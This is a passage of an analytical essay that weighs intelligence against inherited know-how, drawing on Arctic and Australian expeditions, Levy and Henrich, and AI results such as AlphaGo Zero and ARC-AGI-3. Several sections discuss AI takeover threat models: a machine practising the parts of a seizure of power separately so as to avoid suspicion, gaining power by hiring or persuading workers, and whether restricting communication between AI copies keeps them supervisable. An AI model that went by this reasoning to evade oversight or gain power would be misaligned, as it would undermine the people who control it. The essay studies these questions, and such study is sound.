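The closest historical test of greater intelligence is the work of exceptional individuals. Boyd and Richerson discuss John Harrison, who spent 37 years building clocks that could keep time at sea. In 1759, when the best watches were wrong by about a minute a day, he delivered one accurate enough for sailors to calculate their longitude. Boyd and Richerson say that such a large individual contribution is extremely rare, and that Harrison relied on everything earlier clockmakers had learned. His career suggests that a very able person can make much larger advances than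 most people, but it doesn't show what he could have done without the earlier clockmakers' knowledge.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, describe individual learning as an important force within cultural evolution, one that matters most when an innovation is new and rare. Once several versions are in use, people can compare them and copy the best. They argue that fairly weak intelligence, applied by many people over generations, can produce better designs than any single genius. The two sides still dispute how large each improvement is. More intelligent people would presumably make larger or more frequent improvements and develop a good kayak in fewer generations, but the known cases do not show how many fewer.

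### Adding and multiplying

How far intelligence can replace know-how depends on how the two combine. If their effects add together, extra intelligence helps everyone equally, and a newcomer with enough of it can make up for knowing little. If they multiply, extra intelligence helps much less when someone knows little, because they have less knowledge to apply it to. The table uses invented scores, and survival requires a sum of 100 or a product of 2,000.

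| Person | Intelligence | Know-how | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 50 | 60 | 110: lives | 3,000: lives |
| Explorer | 50 | 10 | 60: dies | 500: dies |
| Cleverer newcomer | 90 | 10 | 100: lives | 900: dies |
| Far cleverer newcomer | 200 | 10 | 210: lives | 2,000: lives |

Whether or not more intelligence could have replaced the missing knowledge, we would expect locals to survive and explorers to die, so no number of lost expeditions could settle the question. Only the fate of a more intelligent newcomer could, and there is no such case. Even if survival depends on intelligence multiplied by know-how, enough intelligence can still make up for missing know-how, though it takes more than if the two were added, unless the newcomer has no know-how at all. Every explorer started with some. Franklin's men knew how to shoot, sew and sail, and the castaways on the Auckland Islands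 lived largely on skills from home.

Most of the evidence favours the view that intelligence and knowledge roughly multiply each other's effects. Boyd and colleagues' example of the bow suggests that people of the same ability achieve more when they start from a good design. In Enquist and colleagues' version of Rogers's model, learners who combine copying with their own judgement do better than those who rely on only one. Richerson and Boyd call individual and social learning complementary, and note that across many species the two tend to correlate with each other and with brain size, as if they used the same mental resources.

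In *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success*, a review of Henrich's book, Jason Collins asks whether superior cultural learning is anything more than a high IQ. If it isn't, intelligence and know-how are not separate quantities, because a more intelligent newcomer would also learn faster from any local people he met. Herrmann and colleagues' results suggest that the two abilities are at least partly distinct, since the children were far ahead of the chimpanzees in only one of them. They may be harder to separate in humans. Amundsen seems to have needed both to decide whose skins to buy and then to learn his visitors' words.

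The scores also leave out time. A newcomer starts with a know-how of 10 but learns from each attempt, and a cleverer one learns more. How quickly he catches up depends on how soon he sees the results. A badly built snow house collapses while the builder is watching, so a very intelligent crew with no teacher might have built a usable one within days. But the same crew could not have quickly discovered that its stored food had lost its thiamine, because the men could feel well for months before their legs weakened.

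## The argument applied to a superhuman AI

In 2016 the philosopher Neil Levy used the Franklin and Burke expeditions to argue that many researchers overestimate the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any human. These researchers reason that if people can build a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine should be able to design a better one, and so on, until machines are vastly more intelligent than people. Such machines might destroy humanity out of hostility or indifference, or they might look after people like pampered pets, leaving them nothing important to contribute. Levy expected very intelligent machines to arrive this century but doubted that their intelligence would put them in control.

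### The Martian model

Levy thinks machines could become much more intelligent than humans long before the fate of humans depends on machines, as the fate of gorillas now depends on humans. People easily confuse these two events. He thinks they could be far apart because an individual brain's problem-solving power is different from what he calls intellectual mastery, and humans owe most of their mastery to culture.

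Levy calls the opposing view the Martian model, after the film *The Martian*, in which an astronaut stranded on Mars survives by reasoning through one problem after another. His main academic example of this view is Pinker's idea of the cognitive niche. He offers the two expeditions as evidence against it. He adds that the film was popular with scientists, although science succeeds largely by dividing work among many people.

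Levy also cites an experiment in which researchers showed children and chimpanzees how to pull in sweets with a rake. The demonstrator held the rake with its tines down, so many sweets slipped through the gaps. The chimpanzees turned the rake over and used the flat side, while the children tended to copy the clumsy method. Levy infers that humans evolved to copy because copying local methods usually worked better than reasoning. He adds that human mastery has grown enormously in the last 50,000 years or so, but human intelligence has probably changed much less since the species appeared about 200,000 years ago.

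Levy argues that if the Martian model is wrong about humans, people should distrust their intuition that a more intelligent machine must be more powerful, because that intuition comes from the model. He acknowledges that rivals can win by different means. People, for example, outcompete birds without being able to fly. A machine might therefore dominate through intelligence even though humans did not. Levy removes one reason to expect machines to take control, but he does not show that they would fail.

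Henrich gave a good example of succeeding by different means in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, a March 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Some camels escaped from an Australian expedition, and central Australia now has many feral ones. Camels can smell water from a mile away and digest plants that would poison a person, so they passed what Henrich calls the lost European explorer challenge without learning anything from anyone. A machine also needs electricity and spare parts rather than thiamine and fur boots, so any know-how it lacked would differ from what the Netsilik knew and Franklin's men did not.

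### Where intelligence might be enough

Levy considers two ways intelligence might make culture unnecessary. The first is that culture may help humans mainly by compensating for their mental weaknesses. For instance, people look for evidence that supports their own theories, and a scientific community corrects this because its members favour different theories. A machine designed without this bias would need colleagues less.

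Levy replies that some limits come from the problem rather than the brain. Someone choosing a restaurant could consider the price, the distance, the weather and any number of other things, and thinking faster does not remove the need for rules about what to ignore. He also suggests that bias may be useful in a group, because people who are committed to a theory search harder for evidence than neutral people would. These are reasons to expect that a very intelligent machine would still have some limitations, but they do not show that those limitations would be as severe as ours or that the machine would need human colleagues to overcome them.

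Rapid change could also favour intelligence. If conditions change very quickly, what earlier generations learned goes out of date and working things out afresh becomes more useful, as in Rogers's model. Levy hopes the internet will let people learn from one another fast enough to keep up. But he also expects AI to speed up change, which would favour whoever can solve new problems fastest.

He concedes at the end that superintelligent machines might not need culture, even if humans do, and says he has offered nothing like a decisive argument. The expeditions could not be the basis for one, because everyone in them had roughly the same intelligence.

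### Copies, delays and fatal mistakes

The explorers also had disadvantages unrelated to their intelligence. There were few of them, they saw the results of their choices slowly, and a bad enough mistake killed them. A superhuman AI might share only some of these disadvantages.

People can run many copies of a computer program at once, which can shorten a search. The cook with the poisonous seed had 4,096 recipes to test, at 30 days each, which could take one cook 336 years. A hundred cooks working at the same time would need at most about three years and four months, and 4,096 cooks would need 30 days. Adding more cooks would not shorten the search further, because the illness takes 30 days to appear. Copies also help less when each test depends on the result of the last one, as when a bowmaker improves a bow by stages.

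An AI that copied its program to get 4,096 cooks would still need seeds, water, a fire and someone or something to eat the result for each of them. Getting these takes money or people willing to help. Copying would help the AI most where a test needs only a computer, as in mathematics or much of programming, and least where it has to wait for a crop to grow or a patient to fall ill.

Mistakes would usually harm a program less than they harmed Burke and Wills. Its operators can restore it from a saved version, and other copies can use what the failed one learned. Wills recorded his symptoms carefully, but neither he nor Burke lived to use the diary. However, a backup cannot restore everything a program can lose. If the program damages the only laboratory it can use, or frightens its operators into switching it off, it cannot simply try again.

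A superhuman AI would probably also have people to ask. Franklin's survivors met Inuit briefly and could not speak to them properly, whereas AI systems already converse with people in most widely spoken languages. The AI could pay for help, as Amundsen did when he bought skins for a sewing needle each.

### What a machine can learn from text

In 2016 Levy considered what would happen if AIs almost stopped the world from changing, which he thought unlikely. A fixed stock of human culture would then be all they needed. They could glean human techniques from journals, books, newspapers and novels, "all conveniently digitized for easy access", and their greater intelligence would put them ahead. In a changing world, he argued, they would have to keep adding to that stock.

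Companies now build language models in much the way he imagined. A language model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing, and picks up much of what the writing is about. The most important difference between such a system and a lost explorer is that the system starts with some of the information the explorer lacked. Franklin's officers could have read what Ross wrote about his Netsilik neighbours, but nobody had yet published the detailed ethnographies that Boyd and colleagues drew on. A model that has learned from those ethnographies can describe the scrap of down over the breathing hole, the bell-shaped parka and the skins that line the snow house.

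According to the cultural niche hypothesis, people owe most of their abilities to what they absorb from others. If so, a language model that absorbs a large share of the same material should acquire many of the same abilities, even if it reasons no better than a person. Someone who thinks culture matters more than intelligence therefore has more reason to take language models seriously.

A machine that has learned everything humans have written down still has to discover whatever they have not. *Limits to Learning*, a forum post that draws on Henrich's book, compares a language model's training to human imitation. Imitation is fast while there is something left to imitate, and after that the learner goes back to trial and error. But by then the machine is roughly level with human experts, while Franklin's men were far below that level.

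### What the books leave out

The reply that an AI could learn local know-how from its training text works only if someone has written that know-how down correctly. Much can be missing from the written record. Modern accounts of nardoo, for example, disagree about what made it safe to eat. An AI that had read them all would know how thiaminase works but not how to prepare nardoo as people on Cooper Creek did. It might also confidently repeat the doubtful roasting story, because many writers, including Levy, do. To find out more, it would have to ask someone who knows or run tests.

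Other know-how is too local or too short-lived to be in a book. A hunter can learn from an ethnography how to recognise a seal's breathing hole, but has to go and look to find out which holes the seals are using this week. This is less of an obstacle to a machine with cameras or human informants, though it still needs information from the place itself.

Tacit knowledge is harder to deal with. Henrich told Patel that men in hunter-gatherer societies run fastest and see best in their early twenties, but the best hunters are between 36 and 40. At 18, a hunter does not yet bring home enough to feed himself. He has heard older men talk about hunting all his life, so the skill he gains later must come at least partly from practice. Not all of that skill is tacit, since a hunter also has to learn facts about hundreds of animals, and a machine could learn many of those facts from text. Henrich also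 says that Hadza bowmakers could not tell researchers how a bow would perform in a different wood, because they had only ever made bows the way they had learned, so they had no such information to write down for a machine.

In a note to his paper, Levy asks whether know-how reduces to facts. Jason Stanley argues that it does. On his view, knowing how to catch a seal is knowing that a certain method is a way to catch one. Levy disagrees. If know-how partly resides in a trained body, then even a perfect library would leave some of it out. Levy concludes only that AIs would need suitable bodies to acquire such know-how, not that they could never acquire it. The sailors had bodies but lacked instructions, and a language model without a robot is in nearly the opposite position.

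Much of the know-how that a modern economy depends on is tacit too. Workers in a power station or a chip factory learn much on the job that isn't in the manuals. An AI running these places without people would need robots that could learn the work, and would probably make expensive mistakes at first. But an AI that can employ or persuade the existing workers does not need to have their skills itself, much as Schwatka relied on the skills of his Inuit companions to cross the Arctic.

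### Henrich on AI and the collective brain

In his conversation with Patel, Henrich says that human brains are "not very good at solving problems", and cites the lost explorers as evidence. He does not argue that machines will have the same trouble. Patel suggests that AIs could take cultural learning much further than people can. They could copy everything one of them knew instead of spending eighteen years teaching it, exchange information without putting it into words, and increase their population almost without limit. He says humans would be like the isolated people of Tasmania by comparison.

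Henrich sees great potential in the idea for expanding what he calls the collective brain. By this he means that a society's inventiveness depends more on how many minds it has and how well they are connected than on how clever each one is. He is particularly interested in using AI to help groups of people solve problems, because people bring things they care about and want to invent. He says he has no strong opinions about the larger populations of AIs that Patel describes, so his remarks are better read as suggestions than as predictions.

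Several of Henrich's worries are about useful accidents that a well-organised system might remove. Many inventions began as copying errors that turned out better than the original. Chance meetings also matter, and Henrich mentions a study of Silicon Valley in which companies were more likely to cite each other's patents when their employees went to the same coffee shops. Patel answers that language models already make plenty of mistakes, and that a false statement is not so different from a creative one. Henrich agrees that there may be a way to use these mistakes. But an error helps only if someone notices that it works, as the younger Greenland hunters did when their badly made rudders steadied their kayaks.

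He also worries about uniformity. Suppose twenty people search independently for a solution and each has a one in ten chance of finding it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If twenty copies of one program all make the same guesses, the chance is still 10 per cent. For real copies, the chance would fall in between, because their operators can give them different information or add randomness to their choices. Patel imagines copying the whole culture of a successful company a thousand times and trying it on different problems. Henrich replies that a culture copied too exactly may not suit the world ten years later, but adds that keeping many different versions could fix this.

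Shocks such as wars, pandemics and bad weather also force human societies to try new things. Henrich thinks that a uniform system without enough of these shocks might stagnate. He also doubts that an AI would have thought of some social institutions that he believes made people more cooperative, such as religions with powerful, moralising gods. In his view, nobody designed these institutions for their eventual effects, and they spread because the societies that had them did well over periods much longer than a laboratory test.

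Levy bases his optimism on a similar point about diversity. He argues that a group reasons better when its members disagree, so AIs would have a reason to keep human culture flourishing as a source of different ideas. He admits that they might be able to simulate this diversity instead. Even if they could not, they would only have a reason to keep some people thinking and arguing, not to leave people in charge, and their other goals could outweigh that reason.

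Levy also hopes that people would keep up by borrowing the machines' inventions, as human groups have often borrowed from their rivals. The expeditions give some reason to doubt this. Crozier and Blanky had wintered near Inuit but, as far as anyone knows, had not learned to feed a crew on seals. Henrich told Patel about the Dorset, an Arctic people who lacked the bows that the Inuit brought from Alaska. Some groups in that position copy their neighbours, but by his account the Dorset did not survive the encounter.

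### The dispute over sudden dominance

*Limits to Learning* uses Henrich's account, including the deaths on Arctic expeditions, against the idea that a single superintelligence could take over the world on its first attempt. It argues that machines, like people, can't stray far from what they have learned. Nobody has ever taken over the world, so the machine would have no example to imitate and would have to learn by trying. Its early failures would be conspicuous, and people would respond to them.

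This is a better use of the explorers than a general claim about intelligence, because it identifies a task that a machine could not easily practise. Its weakness is that the machine could practise parts of the task separately. People already ask AI systems to write software, manage businesses and persuade others as ordinary work, so a machine could gain experience of each without arousing suspicion. It would still not have tested them together. How much that would matter depends on the plan, and the explorers' experience provides no evidence on this question.

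The post itself discusses an apparent exception. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, took days to surpass what human players had learned over centuries. *Limits to Learning* explains that self-play gave the program practically unlimited experience, which the real world does not. That seems right, but the exception still shows that a mind doesn't always need to inherit know-how to surpass those who have it. Whether it does depends on how much it can find out for itself, and how easily.

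The post also appeals to scaling laws, which relate how well a language model predicts text to the model's size and the amount of text it learned from. If the amount of text stays the same, making the model larger helps less and less. The post treats size as a measure of thinking and text as a measure of observation, and concludes that lack of experience limits any intelligence. But returns also diminish when the text grows and the model does not, so the laws don't show that experience is the more basic limit. Predicting text is also a different task from doing something for the first time.

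One reader objected that intelligence is partly the ability to learn faster from the same experience, and that some people are far better than others at reusing what they have copied. The writer replied that even John von Neumann, an exceptionally gifted mathematician, did not cure his own cancer or think of putting wheels on his suitcase. The example shows that a brilliant man has limits, which few people would deny. The post still argues that a large group of AIs, working together in the economy and developing their own culture, could become a threat that would be very hard to reverse.

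*How Smart Are Humans?*, another forum post, similarly suggests that the result might be "AI geniuses, but not AI gods". Humans may be only somewhat more intelligent than other primates, say one and a half times, and may have gained most of their advantage from language. A species can acquire language only once, so machines would be unlikely to repeat that gain. This would weaken the common argument that machines could be far more intelligent than humans because humans are far more intelligent than other animals.

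Critics answered that human language is a slow and imperfect way to pass on knowledge. A teacher can spend years on a student who never reaches the same level, while a program can be copied exactly. They argued that if transmission is what made humans powerful, machines should gain even more from it. Another reader thought that a genius running ten thousand times faster, on ten thousand processors, would effectively be a god anyway. The writer accepted most of this and agreed that AIs left unchecked would gain most of the power on Earth.

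The two sides still disagreed about control. The writer thought that if machines owed their power to cooperation, people could limit that power by restricting communication between copies, or their memory and computing power, and still get useful work from them. A critic replied that a group of AIs collectively far more intelligent than any group of people is about as hard to supervise as one superintelligence. The writer has a point as long as people keep the copies apart. Once the copies share what they learn, it is hard to see how supervising them would be easier than supervising a single superintelligence.

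A related dispute concerns how suddenly AI might improve. Some researchers expect a "sharp left turn", a rapid jump in ability across many fields, partly because humans seem to have made one. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the human jump to culture. In most species, each generation learns a great deal, but almost all of it is lost when the animals die. When humans began to pass their learning on, they could use what had previously been lost, and their abilities grew enormously. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* makes the same argument, estimates this untapped gain at roughly a factor of a billion, and finds nothing comparable in AI research.

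Developers do train each new model from scratch, but this wastes little computing, because each leading model uses several times as much as the one before. If the factor is *r*, all the earlier models put together used 1/(*r* − 1) as much as the newest. With *r* = 10, even perfect reuse of the earlier work would add only about 11 per cent.

This is a good reason not to expect a human-style jump from reusing past training, but it does not cover everything that AI systems might learn after training. Thousands of copies at work might each solve new problems without their successors receiving any of the solutions. A way of passing those solutions on could then produce the kind of gain that Pope describes. The argument is also about the speed of improvement, so machines that improved steadily could still overtake people.

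### Which machines the argument constrains

The explorers are good evidence about a superhuman AI only if the AI shares the limitations that made them fail. It would have to be isolated from people who have the knowledge it needs, not trained on their writings, and unable to experiment quickly or with few resources. The table applies these conditions to four kinds of system.

| System | Does the argument apply? | Reason |
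|---|---|---|
| One machine with no human data, facing a physical task with slow results | Yes, unless its intelligence makes up the difference | It has to discover everything itself, and each test takes a long time |
| A machine trained on human writing that must succeed in secret at something new | Partly | It knows a great deal but cannot practise the whole task openly |
| Many copies trained on human writing, with people willing to teach or work for them | Very little | They inherit know-how, share results and can borrow the skills they lack |
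| A machine with no human data, learning a game that it can simulate exactly | No | It can test ideas almost without limit |

The AI that most worries the people Levy was answering would probably start closer to the third row than the first. Its developers would train it on human writing, run many copies and connect it to people who wanted it to be useful. Its main remaining weakness would be that it depended on those people for skills, materials and electricity. John King was in a similar position among the Yandruwandha, who could stop feeding a guest by moving camp. People could likewise refuse to work for a machine, but this would be effective only if enough of them saw the danger in time and refused, and only until machines could do the work themselves.

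## AI systems in unfamiliar tasks without human guidance

An AI system in the position of Franklin's men would have no human practice to draw on, no instructions and little room for mistakes. Researchers have tested AI systems under some of these conditions. In 2017, for example, DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play Go without studying human games.

### A Go player with no human games

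Go players take turns placing stones on a board and try to surround more territory than their opponent. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned largely from millions of moves by human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human moves. According to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), it started with only the rules and beat the original AlphaGo 100 games to 0 after three days of training. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that it practiced by playing about five million games against itself.

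AlphaGo Zero combined a neural network with a search. The network estimated which moves in a position were promising and who would win. The search used those estimates to explore possible continuations, and usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's moves and the actual winner, which made the search stronger in the next games. The first moves were random, and the process required no human examples.

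AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that people already played, then came to play previously unknown ones more often. Human beginners learn the ladder early, a chase in which one player drives the other's stones across the board, but the program mastered it only late in training.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without inherited know-how, but DeepMind gave it things the explorers never had. It had the exact rules, so it could work out how any move would change the board without making it. Every game ended with a definite winner, and losing did no harm. It played five million games in three days, which would take a person playing five games a day more than 2,700 years.

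Later in 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* extended a similar method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Until then, strong chess programs had depended on a lot of human work specific to chess. The new program, AlphaZero, did not need that work, but it still needed the rules of each game.

### Games without instructions

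The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of machine intelligence, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It is a set of 135 small video games in which players must work out for themselves what the controls do and how to win. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can click on a square or press a few keys, including an undo key in some games. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so a player needs little beyond a basic sense of objects, shapes and movement. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

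People can solve all the games, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's paper on the test. The Foundation gave each game to ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two completed every level at the first attempt. The human result of 100 per cent therefore means that some ordinary people can solve each game, not that everyone can solve them all. A typical attempt lasted about seven minutes.

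A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a typical person who completed the level. If the person took 10 actions and the model takes 20, the model gets 25 per cent for that level. If it takes 100, it gets 1 per cent. Thinking between moves doesn't count. At release, the best of the leading language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives a best score of 0.37 per cent, from an earlier set of figures that compared models with the second-best of the ten players.

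Much simpler programs had already made some progress. In the summer of 2025 the Foundation held a contest on a few preview games. The winner, a small neural network that learned by trial which actions changed the picture, scored 12.58 per cent. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes another program, which mapped the situations it had reached and explored from them systematically. It also did much better than the leading language models of the time, which had scored zero on the preview.

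These programs were more like a newcomer without help than AlphaGo Zero was, because they had neither the rules nor a store of human writing. They could try a great many useless actions because each one did almost no harm. The explorers on Cooper Creek would have died sooner if they had tried everything in a similar way.

### Astra and the value of remembering

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use the memory features its own developer built, which for Astra also preserve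 its hidden reasoning between moves and condense older material when the record grows long.

OpenAI had complained about this in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's older model GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The model's overall score rose from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, a co-founder of the Foundation, replied that it was fair to use general settings open to all of a company's customers, but not software made for the test.

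Keeping its earlier work helped Astra more than extra reasoning did. With the Provider Adapter it scored 96.7 per cent even on the lowest reasoning setting, while with the Standard harness it never scored above 62.7 per cent. This fits Boyd and colleagues' view that keeping what one has learned can matter more than reasoning ability, although it happened within a single game and so is not cumulative culture.

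On its highest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average, so it did not succeed by trying everything. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after machines could finish the games. But Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the Foundation paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

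In a separate test, Astra could also write and run its own code. In a maze game, it first wrote a program to find its way, then added others for guards and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. *ARC-AGI-3*'s human testers had no such tools. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) describes a new collection of people's spoken thoughts as they play these games, which researchers can compare with the models' records to see how people and models explore.

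Other models have since matched Astra. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. The list does not label the harness, but its entry for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter score.

### What the models already knew

Astra and its rivals could not learn the rules of a new game from the human writing they were trained on, but they could learn how people form a hypothesis, test it and keep records. In this respect the models resemble the *Grafton*'s crew, who knew little about the Auckland Islands but brought useful crafts from home. The models' success shows that a machine can manage without know-how specific to the task, at least in games like these, but not that it could manage without anything it had learned from people.

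The models may also have had more specific preparation. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed it after the format of the games was public. Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles, though nobody outside the company knows whether it did. The researcher Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on a private set of puzzle games and found a much smaller improvement over its predecessor. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

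If the model had practised on similar puzzles, it was more like the hunters on Edgeøya, who already knew how to live in that part of the Arctic. Ning's results do not cover Astra, which may adapt better. The Foundation deliberately made its private games different from the public ones, so practice on the public games alone would not have been enough.

Learning from human writing does not by itself make a model good at these games. In October 2026, Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82 per cent and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42 per cent, although language models like these also learn from vast amounts of text. The gap between them and Astra could come from size, later training or the harness, so it does not measure intelligence alone. But the gap is hard to explain by the amount of human writing alone, which suggests that something besides inherited information makes a large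 difference.

In March the Foundation argued in *ARC-AGI-3* that AI models, unlike people, reason well only in fields where they know a lot and can check their answers exactly. The autumn scores weaken this claim but don't refute it, because the games let a player check an idea almost at once, and nobody outside the companies knows how much practice the models had.

### Novices in a laboratory

Much of the know-how the explorers lacked was physical, which a grid of coloured squares cannot test. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models could help beginners do difficult practical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet without AI models, and the other 77 could also use the leading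 models of mid-2025.

Participants worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers set goals for five tasks modelled on work in virology, but gave no instructions for reaching them. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the group with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). This difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

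The group with language models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that the models made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The models could therefore have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely. Participants with the models also tended to get further through the steps, even when they did not finish.

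The low success rate in both groups is more relevant to the explorers than the small difference between the groups. Only 9 of 153 people completed the core tasks, although all 153 could search the internet and try again as often as they liked. Some of the failures are weak evidence about know-how, because 25 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, but most of those who stayed to the end also failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the view that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. The models were also often wrong about the materials one task required.

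This trial tested people taking advice from AI models, and the models dated from the same summer in which the leading ones scored zero on the ARC-AGI-3 preview. Newer models might give much better advice, but a beginner would still have to carry it out and describe what went wrong.

### Delay, mistakes and guidance

| Setting | Guidance from people | When results appear | Cost of a failed attempt |
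|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Exact rules, no human games | At the end of each game | Almost nothing |
| Astra in ARC-AGI-3 | No instructions, but training on human writing | Usually after each move | Extra moves and a lower score |
| Novices in the laboratory | The internet, plus language models for half of them | Often after days | Time and materials |
| Burke and Wills on nardoo | A few weeks of contact with the Yandruwandha | After weeks | Their health, then their lives |

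The machines did best where they got quick feedback and mistakes had minor consequences. The novices had far more written guidance for their task than AlphaGo Zero had for Go, and most of them failed. Quick, low-stakes trials may matter more than guidance, and fast feedback certainly shortens a search. But the comparison is also between programs and people, and between games and work with living cells, so it cannot show how much each difference contributed.

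Researchers could separate some of these factors by changing the games. They could delay the effect of each move, remove the undo key and level restarts, and end the game for good after a serious mistake. Testing models and people on the same versions, with one change at a time, would show which change lowered each group's performance most. A model that still did well with all the changes in place would be better evidence than any score so far that intelligence can make up for missing local know-how.
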